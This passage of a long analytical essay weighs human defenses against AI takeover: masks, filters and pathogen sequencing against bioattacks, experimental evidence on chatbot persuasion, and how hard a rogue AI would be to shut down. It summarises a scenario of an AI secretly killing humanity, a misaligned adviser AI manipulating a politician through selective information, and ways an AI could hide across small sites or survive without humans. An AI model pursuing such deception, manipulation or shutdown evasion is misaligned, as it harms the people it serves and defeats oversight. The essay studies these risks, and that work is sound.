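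The cheapest part is an elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask that filters out about 99% of the particles the wearer would otherwise breathe in. A version without an exhaust valve also filters out about 99% of the particles the wearer breathes out, so when two people both wear one, about 10,000 times fewer particles pass between them. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles, one of the most contagious diseases known. The mask fits about 90% of faces without special training, its filters last six months in use, and tests suggest it will keep for 20 years in storage.

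Wiblin paid about $50 for his mask. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that mass production could bring the price down to $10. At that price, buying one for every American would cost about $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over the life of the masks. He says the United States spends about $10 billion a year on missile defense. A mask for everyone on Earth would cost roughly $80 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the world's annual economic output, whereas the standing defense in the toy model used up a fifth of everything people had.

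The masks exist, but at the time of the interview he knew of no government that planned to buy them for its population. He also admitted that he had never worn one for a full working week, that condensation builds up inside, and that beards break the seal. An attack could arrive before anyone knew to put one on. Still, stockpiling masks doesn't limit what an aligned AI can do, and masks let the people it depends on go to work during an outbreak.

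People also need air they can safely breathe without a mask while they eat and sleep. Ordinary ventilation and filters already remove many germs. *Far-UVC* lamps emit ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs but barely penetrates human skin, so they are meant to run while people are in the room. Snyder-Beattie wants more studies and wider use of germ-killing ultraviolet light, but he doubts that anyone could install it everywhere within two years. Wiblin described the lamps as expensive and hard to produce in large numbers.

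A faster option would be to fill rooms with a thin vapor of certain glycols, chemicals found in theatrical fog. Studies in the 1940s, some in military barracks, found that the vapor could cut the number of live germs in the air by a factor of about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie expects a factor closer to 30 in real buildings, because air keeps moving in and out. American industry already makes enough glycol for all the country's industrial floor space and many homes. He thinks the vapor is very safe, though he would like more research on breathing it for long periods.

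None of this would be enough if the germs were in the outdoor air, as they might be with mirror bacteria. People would need shelters in which a fan pushes air in through a fine filter, so that air leaks out through the cracks and never in. Laboratories keep mice without working immune systems alive this way, and such a mouse costs only about ten times as much as an ordinary one. Snyder-Beattie estimates that 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through such a filter. This estimate is based on a calculation, and he said somebody still needed to test whether people could convert their homes in an emergency.

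The best protection depends on the threat. RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense* considers a "fast" pathogen that spreads rapidly between people, a "silent" one that spreads widely before anybody has symptoms, and a "saturating" one that permeates the environment. Masks would help most against the fast one. Surviving the saturating one would require sealed spaces and enough protected workers to keep supplying food, water and power.

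Cleaner air and filtered shelters would take money, materials and electricity away from other projects, but they wouldn't restrict what an aligned AI could do. The main exception is a shelter that cuts its occupants off from the outside world, because principals who are hard to reach will be slow to answer their AI's questions.

### Detection and medicine

Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients arrive with unexplained symptoms. This works reasonably well for diseases that make people ill quickly. Chinese scientists sequenced the virus behind COVID-19 within two weeks of the first known cluster. But it works badly when a pathogen can spread long before it makes people noticeably ill. HIV spread for decades before anyone identified it, partly because serious symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear.

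*Metagenomic sequencing* is a way to look for new germs without waiting for sick patients. A laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample and looks for anything unexpected, rather than testing for particular viruses. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, does this with sewage from more than 20 places in the United States. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 it would be able to detect a new pathogen before 1% of a population had caught it.

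By the time 1% of people in the United States are infected, more than three million people have the disease, which is too late to contain most outbreaks. Detecting it at 0.1% takes roughly ten times as much sampling and money. But if a silent disease won't start killing people for months or years, finding it at 1% could still save almost everyone, because the other 99% would have time to protect themselves. A warning also makes people willing to spend. If the United States devoted half its economy to an emergency, roughly the share it spent on the Second World War, it would spend about $40 billion a day.

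Sequencing doesn't slow an aligned AI. AI should also be good at finding one unfamiliar sequence among billions of familiar ones, because that is a data problem.

Snyder-Beattie expects masks and filters to protect people until vaccines and drugs can get them out of a disaster. COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year to produce, and health organizations now hope to cut the time for a new vaccine to 100 days. Even that would be too slow on its own. When the omicron variant reached China, it infected something like 80% of the population within six weeks. An attacker could also choose a germ that is hard to vaccinate against. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine after 40 years of work.

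In the long run, medicine might favor the defender. Snyder-Beattie calls his argument for this the "wrench hypothesis". Anything that copies itself has to take in nutrients and run delicate molecular machinery, so there should always be some molecule that jams that machinery, like a wrench in a set of gears. Antibiotics already work this way. The defender also moves second, and can study a particular germ and attack several of its weak points at once. The difficulty is finding a molecule that doesn't also jam human cells, then testing it and making enough for everyone. He describes the argument as speculative and doesn't expect the technology within the two and a half years he set for the rest of his plan.

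Of these protections, medicine depends most on aligned AI being good at biology. Rules that kept AI away from dangerous biological knowledge could therefore slow medical defenses as well as attacks, a problem that masks and filters don't have.

### Would defenses improve as fast as attacks?

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025 as their best guess about the next few years of AI. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 gains the trust of governments and fills the countryside with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way. It secretly infects nearly everyone with biological weapons that kill most of them within hours, then sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

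Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to this ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He points out that the attacker's technology improves enormously in the story while everybody else's stays about the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

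Buterin backs this up with a rough calculation. If cleaner air cut the spread of a disease fourfold, instant testing and quarantine cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system cut it by a factor of 1.5, together they would cut it 18-fold. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20. A person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would bring that below one, so the outbreak would die out.

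The result is sensitive to the guesses. If the three measures cut transmission only tenfold, each measles case still leads to 1.5 new ones and the disease keeps spreading. Buterin gives no evidence for the individual factors, and an attacker would presumably look for something worse than measles. But Buterin argues only that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already has a comfortable position and a lot to lose, not that people would come out unharmed. Snyder-Beattie makes the same argument for his masks.

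Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that Buterin had assumed people would have loyal AI to help them, which they don't in that ending. Humanity never learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so every advanced AI that could design the sensors and filters is on the attacker's side. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, added that these AIs could fail to build any defense that mattered, or build it badly.

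Tom Davidson, who also joined the discussion, thought people might catch them doing this, since a company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects and get suspicious if its AI had missed the best ones. Kokotajlo replied that a few employees might well become suspicious but would never persuade enough of their colleagues. Kokotajlo's reply seems plausible for a company whose leaders already trust the AI.

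But the strategy-stealing assumption is about a world with aligned AI, which these replies leave out. For that case, Kokotajlo concedes most of what Buterin wants. He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, including one with biological weapons, and that a rival company with an aligned AI could prepare quickly enough. But he doubts that such a rival would be close enough behind. He expects that an aligned AI six months behind would lose, perhaps because the stronger AI would think of something the aligned AI had missed.

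Davidson considered a six-month delay tolerable because building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years, and a takeover would too. This may be too optimistic for biological attacks, because the defender has to put filters in millions of buildings, while the attacker needs only enough material to start an outbreak. Aligned AI could design a better filter in an afternoon, but people would still have to wait for someone to install it. This wait is a good reason to buy masks now, since they need no installation and keep for 20 years.

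Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much to rely on such protection. Buterin wants societies to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a universal surveillance system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. Kokotajlo would prefer armor where it works, but he points out that we deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because it isn't practical for everyone to wear body armor. Masks and filters are cheap enough to be practical armor against many diseases. They don't protect against drones, though, and Snyder-Beattie sees vulnerability to a combined attack as one of the main weaknesses of his own plan.

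## How easily could an attacker change what people want?

Masks and filters don't protect people from persuasion. If an unaligned AI could easily persuade people to want something else, it wouldn't need to start a plague. Researchers can study persuasion much more directly than engineered diseases because volunteers can safely take part. But they have mostly studied opinions about policies and politicians, and an attacker would need to change more than opinions like these to change what people want.

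Suppose again that an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants". An attacker could change Paul's *opinion*, for instance by convincing him that a company is trustworthy. It could get him to take an *action*, such as signing a contract with that company. Or it could change his *values*, meaning what he would still want after plenty of time to think and a fair chance to hear the other side.

Human vulnerability to persuasion is a problem mainly because persuasion can change people's values. Paul's AI can still try to serve what he really wants when he has a mistaken opinion, and he may change his mind back. But if his values change, neither he nor the AI will see anything to correct.

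A temporary change in what someone wants can do lasting damage if it leads them to do something nobody can undo. Suppose Paul's AI carries out his instructions immediately. If an attacker changes Paul's opinion and he signs away control of the AI in the first week, the attack succeeds even if the change would have faded within a month. This kind of attack makes most sense when a few people direct a powerful AI, because the attacker has few minds to change and gains a lot from each.

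The premise that an attacker can easily change what people want therefore needs evidence that AI can either change people's lasting values or reliably get particular people to do drastic things.

### Opinions about policy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated how much they agreed with a political opinion, chatted by text with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated the opinion again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. On average, the chatbots moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

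The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes a chatbot more persuasive.

| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (freely available models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
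| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Choosing among drafts made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger one from OpenAI. This supports the claim that persuasion takes few resources, since an attacker doesn't need the biggest computers.

The last row is more reassuring, because many people fear that AI will use personal information to find each person's weak spot. But the models knew at most a person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it, and nine facts such as age and political party. An AI that had read Paul's email for ten years would know far more about him.

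Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the accuracy of one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when they told it to rely on facts. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

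### Against champion debaters

These numbers would be less worrying if a good human persuader could match them. Politicians and executives already deal with lobbyists and salespeople, and most of them don't give up control of their organizations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this by having AI compete with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, they tried to persuade 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

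The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, four of whom had been world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 7.2 for winners of an online persuasion tournament, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for laypeople. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, and no individual layperson or debater had an estimated effect larger than the AI average.

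The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by only one point, which could be due to chance. Making the AI write messages about as short as the debaters', and take about as long to write them, made much more difference. Under those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters.

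The AI's advantage therefore came largely from volume. Its normal messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. It seems much more likely that the AI persuaded people by giving them a lot of information than by using a secret technique for controlling minds. But these results don't rule out such a technique, because the researchers told the models to persuade by giving information and didn't ask them to look for stranger methods.

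An attacker would also have to get its target to read all this. The participants were paid volunteers who spent about 14 minutes on a typical conversation with a stranger, whereas the head of a company or a government can stop reading.

### From opinions to actions

Changing what people think may not be the best way to change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. The two experiments included 14,779 people in total, some of whom chatted with an AI about something neutral instead. Compared with that group, people who had a conversation of about seven minutes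 with a persuasive chatbot were more likely to sign, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight chatbot strategies and found that those that changed opinions most were not those that got the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition but the worst for getting people to sign it, with a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

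In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, but this was based on 15 versions of the chatbot, so the true correlation could easily be much higher. Still, the researchers found that opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

An attacker may be able to manipulate Paul, who directs an AI, without changing his mind. It can look for something he is already inclined to do, such as dismissing a colleague he distrusts, and get him to do it this week. Someone trying to protect Paul by checking whether his opinions had changed would find nothing wrong.

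AI can also persuade people to donate money. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

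But people give up a pound they have just received much more easily than they give up power. Someone about to hand over control of an AI has good reason to take time and ask other people first. None of these experiments tested a decision nearly that important.

### How long the effects last

A new opinion that disappears in a few weeks can hardly have changed someone's values, so several researchers have followed up with their participants.

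In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had American voters chat with a bot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. More than 2,300 people took part, chatting for about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Support for the bot's candidate rose by only 2 or 3 points out of 100, though the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* notes that this is more than political advertising achieves on average.

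Belief in conspiracy theories seems to change more durably. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and others, short conversations with a chatbot weakened such belief by 20% on average (cited in Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*).

| What the AI changed | Study | Time until follow-up | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions about policy | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% of the effect |
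| Support for a candidate | Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | About a third |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Costello and others, 2024 | 2 months | No significant fading |
| Opinions about policy | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Donations | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |

Most of these effects fade quickly. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The conspiracy study is an exception, perhaps because the chatbot gave people specific facts they could remember and check.

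This is good evidence that one conversation with today's AI rarely changes what a person will think about a policy a year later. But an attacker could have many conversations with the same person. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation adds 10 points and that 40% of any change survives a month. The total effect would then level off at about 17 points with one conversation a month, and at more than 50 with one a week. The tenth conversation might actually add much less than the first, because the target has heard the arguments before, or more, because the target has come to trust the speaker. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that future research test repeated conversations.

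### Persuading people of false things

People would have some natural protection if true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, looked for such an advantage. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance.

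So arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on average, but it produced very large changes more often. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

Asymmetric persuasion requires that people be easier to argue into simple values than into subtle ones. An experiment on factual beliefs can't settle whether they are, but it gives no reason to expect that people will reject a bad idea merely because it is bad.

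The spread of results matters more than the average when an attacker targets particular people. Suppose ten people jointly direct an AI, and each has a 7% chance of changing their mind that dramatically. If these changes are independent, the chance that at least one person changes their mind is about 52%. If the attacker needs six of the ten, the chance falls to about one in 50,000.

The false beliefs were also easy to correct. One participant was 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behavior. Their confidence rose to 99% after they talked to the AI, then fell to 10% after a second conversation that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, the correction left average belief below where it had started. Costello and colleagues corrected every participant they had misled, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. An attacker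 wouldn't arrange a correction, and might try to prevent one.

### Influence that people might welcome

A big change of opinion isn't necessarily a sign of an attack, because people also change their minds when they hear a good argument. Anyone worried about persuasion has to tell helpful persuasion from harmful persuasion, preferably without first deciding which opinions are correct.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tried to do this by comparing AI with deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading material, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The result estimates what the public would think if it had time to consider the issues properly.

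The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls and asked 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six AI models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed some of these proposals, and the rest discussed travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone, and the participants treated them as discussion partners. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the chat had changed their views.

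Average opinion tended to move the way it had in the deliberative polls. People who chatted about travel showed no such pattern, so the conversations about the proposals probably caused it. The six models had very similar effects. The deliberative polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but talking to AI didn't. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, though they didn't test this.

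This is encouraging about ordinary chatbots, but a hostile AI could pass the same test. It could discuss 64 of the 65 proposals honestly, manipulate people on the one that matters to its goals, and still show agreement on average. The researchers warn against training models to match the polls, and note that AI and deliberation might move opinions in the same direction for different reasons.

### Moral advice

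Moral judgments are closer to values than opinions about tax or voting systems are. Landes and colleagues studied advice about everyday moral problems. In one problem, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, but a stranger then offers $300. The advice was either to keep the promise or to sell to the stranger.

In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice on six such problems. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but half the participants thought it came from a human philosopher. People who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the supposed source did not significantly affect how far they followed the advice.

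The second study tested whether an AI has to earn people's trust before they will follow its moral advice. Its 490 participants answered a moral question, asked a chatbot for help with other problems, and then answered the same moral question again after reading the chatbot's advice on it. For half of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to give useless help. It advised one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. These participants recognized that the help was terrible, yet they were as likely to follow the chatbot's later moral advice as people who had seen it give good answers.

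In a third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, and obviously absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice as it comes and follow it if it seems good enough.

This suggests that influencing moral judgments may be easy even for an AI with a bad reputation. But someone persuaded to sell a laptop to a stranger can still value both money and promises, and only change which seems more important in this case. The studies also didn't measure whether people still agreed with the advice a week later.

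### The trusted adviser

All of these experiments involve short encounters with an AI that the participants have little reason to rely on. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that this is the wrong thing to worry about. It says AI persuasion will probably look more like good advice from an assistant that has been right about nearly everything than like the salesman's pitch people imagine.

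The main example is a politician whose AI is trying to get rid of one of her longtime advisers. The AI once warned her about an infrastructure bill, she ignored the warning, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells her the adviser is secretly undermining her.

Over the next month, other evidence seems to support the claim. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank publishes charts showing that his foreign policy advice has been consistently wrong. Voters send angry emails about an issue he told her to ignore. All of this traces back in some way to the same AI. When she asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

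The argument behind the story goes roughly like this:

1. The AI gives useful advice for a long time, so people do better when they believe it.
2. People ask it to summarize documents and choose what they should read, because they can't keep up otherwise.
3. It can then mislead them mostly by selecting true information, with few outright lies.
4. The people they might check with rely on the same AI.
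5. Anyone who insists on checking everything works more slowly and loses out to those who don't.

Getting the politician to distrust one honest person might be enough for an attacker, especially if AI could influence many such decisions. The author doesn't claim that AI could convince people of anything at all. It couldn't persuade her that 1 + 1 = 3, for example.

The fourth step means that a group gets less protection from its size. The one-in-50,000 chance of winning over six people out of ten was based on each person deciding independently. If all ten read summaries written by the same AI, one campaign could mislead the whole group.

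A commenter on the essay thought this exaggerated the danger. Decision-makers already depend on technical experts, who often have their own aims and may overstate threats from their field or let their politics affect their advice. These experts have a lot of influence without being extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived it. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar problems unless events became so hard to follow that leaders had to defer to the AIs on almost everything. The commenter also doubted that AI companies would let their models speak freely about the biggest questions, such as whether AI itself is safe.

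The author replied that human experts have much less reach, because an expert can't easily influence everybody around a leader at once and the leader still does most of the thinking about whom to believe. An AI could be both an executive assistant and a brilliant adviser, and most of what the leader reads could pass through it. The author had in mind AI that beats humans at every job they can do remotely and makes AI research a hundred times faster.

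The commenter agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to AI that capable on every question of strategy. But the commenter thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this, because leaders would defer to the AI for its competence, whether or not it was good at arguing.

The commenter is right about the word, because a leader who defers to a dishonest adviser still has the same values and is only wrong about how to achieve them. The adviser argument therefore describes a way to control what a few powerful people do without changing what they want, though that control might be all the attacker needs.

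The politician's own AI is also working against her. Paul's AI is on his side, so an attacker would have to reach him through his staff, his inbox and the reports he reads. With 1% of the world's resources, the attacker might control only a small part of these, and Paul's AI could warn him about the manipulation. The story fits Paul much better if he wrongly believes his AI is aligned, but then alignment has failed, and the fragility of his mind isn't the main problem.

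Experiments don't yet show how much a good record would help an adviser. A good record made no difference in the moral advice studies, but participants saw the chatbot's record for only a few minutes, whereas the politician has seen her adviser save her career. Trust seems to matter in some settings. In one experiment, ChatGPT corrected common misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*).

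### Lasting values

The adviser argument depends on how people change after months or years with the same AI. None of the experiments above followed people who relied on one chatbot for that long, and none tested whether a change lasted through a long period of reflection. Even the ten-month follow-up measured the remaining effects of brief conversations.

There are some signs that long use can do more. The adviser essay mentions in passing that some people are "being persuaded into chatbot psychosis", meaning delusions that take hold while someone talks with a chatbot. Such a delusion is closer to a change of values than a new opinion about tax is, because a person may reorganize their whole life around it. But individual cases don't show how common this is, or whether the chatbot caused the delusion or went along with one that had already begun.

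They also don't show that an attacker could choose the result. To redirect Paul's AI, the attacker would have to give Paul a particular goal while leaving him convincing enough to stay in charge. If he became visibly delusional, his colleagues would probably stop taking his instructions, and the attacker would gain little more than by making him ill.

The attacker would also find it hard to practice. The software that picked the most persuasive replies learned from more than 56,000 conversations, each with a rating of the person's opinion soon afterwards. If an AI used the same method to learn how to change people's values for ten years, it would have to wait ten years to find out which attempts had worked. A very capable AI might need less trial and error, or might find an early sign that a change would last. An AI company could also gradually build suitable records by running a chatbot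 that people use every day.

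## Are AI systems harder to attack than people?

Christiano conceded that machines' reliance on infrastructure could be a greater liability than people's reliance on ecosystems. If an unaligned AI is as easy to attack as its human opponents, human fragility may give it no advantage.

### Copies and backups

The best reason to think an AI is hard to destroy is that it can be copied. Training an AI produces a long list of numbers called *weights*, which encode whatever goal the AI has. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Aging and disease don't affect stored weights, and anybody with the file can copy it, keep it for decades and start the AI again on suitable hardware.

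Copying also lets AIs multiply quickly. Raising a skilled adult takes about twenty years, but running another copy of a skilled AI takes only a spare computer. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs no smarter than people could still defeat humanity, because copying could soon let them rival it in population and resources.

A recent war showed how much backups matter. In March 2026, drones hit two data centers run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. According to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*, the strikes impaired two of the three sites in AWS's UAE region. AWS told customers to restore their data from backups in other regions and expected its own recovery to take at least a day.

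Six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in one of the three UAE zones, as Haranas reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers with a copy of their data on another continent could carry on, and an AI that expected an attack would presumably keep a copy of itself that far away too.

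But a backup preserves an AI's goal, not its influence. Suppose people discover a rogue AI and seize its computers and bank accounts. A copy on a hard drive still has the same goal, but it can't act until somebody runs it, and then it starts with no resources. To survive as a competitor, the AI would need a second copy already running somewhere else, with resources of its own.

### Data centers are hard to hide

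Running a powerful AI at scale takes a very large building. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle first. Amazon built the site for Anthropic, and Epoch AI estimates that its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Cooling adds roughly another fifth at peak. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin more than twice as large for 2028.

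These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Its researchers use satellite images and building permits, and they can often infer a site's power from the cooling equipment outside. If a small research group can gather this information, an army certainly can, and data centers of this size are about as easy to locate as cities.

Large data centers hold a lot of the world's AI hardware. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large American sites account for about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million chips delivered worldwide, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100. According to Epoch AI, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Data centers also cluster geographically. TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20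 biggest* reports that Northern Virginia has nearly 12% of the largest cloud companies' capacity, though much of that capacity is used for ordinary computing.

An AI with 1% of those 15 million chips would have 150,000, fewer than the average at the 13 American sites, so it could fit inside a single building. If people knew which building, they could disconnect it from the grid in an afternoon. An AI that wanted to survive would probably spread itself over many small sites or rented machines. Epoch AI admits that data centers using less than 100 megawatts are harder to find, and that together they use a significant amount of power.

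Size makes hardware vulnerable, and the side with 99% of the hardware has more of it in plain sight. An unaligned AI could know where nearly all of its opponents' computers are while its opponents don't know where its own are. Humans also have an advantage, because they own the buildings and can inspect them. Which advantage matters more depends on how well people can spot a program running where it shouldn't be.

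Making new chips in secret would be much harder. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026. AI chips also need special fast memory and advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that in 2025 four chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both, measured by value.

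People don't depend on anything as concentrated as TSMC's chip production. Farms, wells and doctors are spread around the world. But the damage from losing TSMC would arrive slowly. The research group AI Impacts puts the lifetime of an AI chip at about five to seven years, so an AI that lost its supply of new chips would stop growing at once but could keep running for several years.

### How long will AI need human workers?

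Hardware also needs people to maintain it, so an AI that killed everyone might destroy itself, and AI Impacts argues that it would. People run the power plants and make the chips and replacement parts. Much of what they know isn't written down, and other organizations have struggled to copy it.

A very capable AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself. But according to AI Impacts, it could be confident of this only after practicing, and people could notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. If the AI skipped the practice, its future would depend on skills it had never tested.

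A commenter on the essay objected that it never considers the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious ways to make the problem smaller. The AI doesn't have to keep the whole grid running. If everyone were dead, millions of chips and solar panels would be left behind. A few copies running on solar power could use remote-controlled robots to scavenge parts and build more robots, and they would have years before the chips wore out. This sounds much more feasible than rebuilding TSMC in a month, but it still requires robots that can do unfamiliar repairs without human help.

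Such an AI would have to achieve what Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, calls *self-sufficiency*. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first it might grow by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips, and build the data centers and power plants to run them. Cotra thinks this might be possible within five years and is more likely than not by early 2036.

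The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the two, he gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median guess was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Much of Cotra and Lee's disagreement is about robots. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, but they aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their software, which would improve along with the rest of AI. Lee is more worried about their bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades while repairing its own cuts. Better software wouldn't make a robot a good replacement if its elbow motor wore out after a week.

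Lee also thinks that useful machines spread slowly even when they work. Six years earlier, he had visited a company whose sidewalk robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He expects that going from a humanoid prototype with all of a person's abilities to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years.

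They then discussed what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks. Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra gave two reasons to expect AI to do better. Companies will already have trained AI on much of this work, because automating it is profitable, and a more intelligent AI should be able to learn the rest by experiment.

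Cotra's first reason seems strong for chip factories, which can't keep up with demand, but weaker for the thousands of less profitable industries that supply them. She expects general-purpose robots to handle the work of those industries, so her argument again depends on whether anyone can build good enough robots.

The threat could change before AI replaces every worker. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. She can imagine this falling to a few thousand, who might do unskilled jobs while wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI can tell them what to do. Lee agrees that AI could direct people this way a decade or more before it could do without them, but he thinks it would still need tens of millions, because even one job that robots can't do at a mine in Chile requires someone to be there.

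The number of workers an AI needs matters because it would have to recruit or coerce them. Nobody could secretly do that with tens of millions of people, but a few thousand might be possible, as a cult or a small private army. Cotra wants researchers to map every step of AI production and track how many people could die without affecting the AIs. Nobody has such a map yet, so the figure of tens of millions is a guess that both of them find reasonable.

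AI systems' dependence on people might also end more suddenly than Lee's examples suggest. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, describes three stages in the automation of any industry. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can just barely produce something without people, *parity* when losing the AIs would slow production more than losing the humans, and *supremacy* when removing the humans would speed production up. An attacker needs only adequacy in AI production, as long as it can survive the years of slow production that follow. Cotra thinks AI research is already very close to adequacy. If AI then speeds up its own research, the resulting AIs might learn to mine and repair with much less training, mostly leaving the task of building enough robots.

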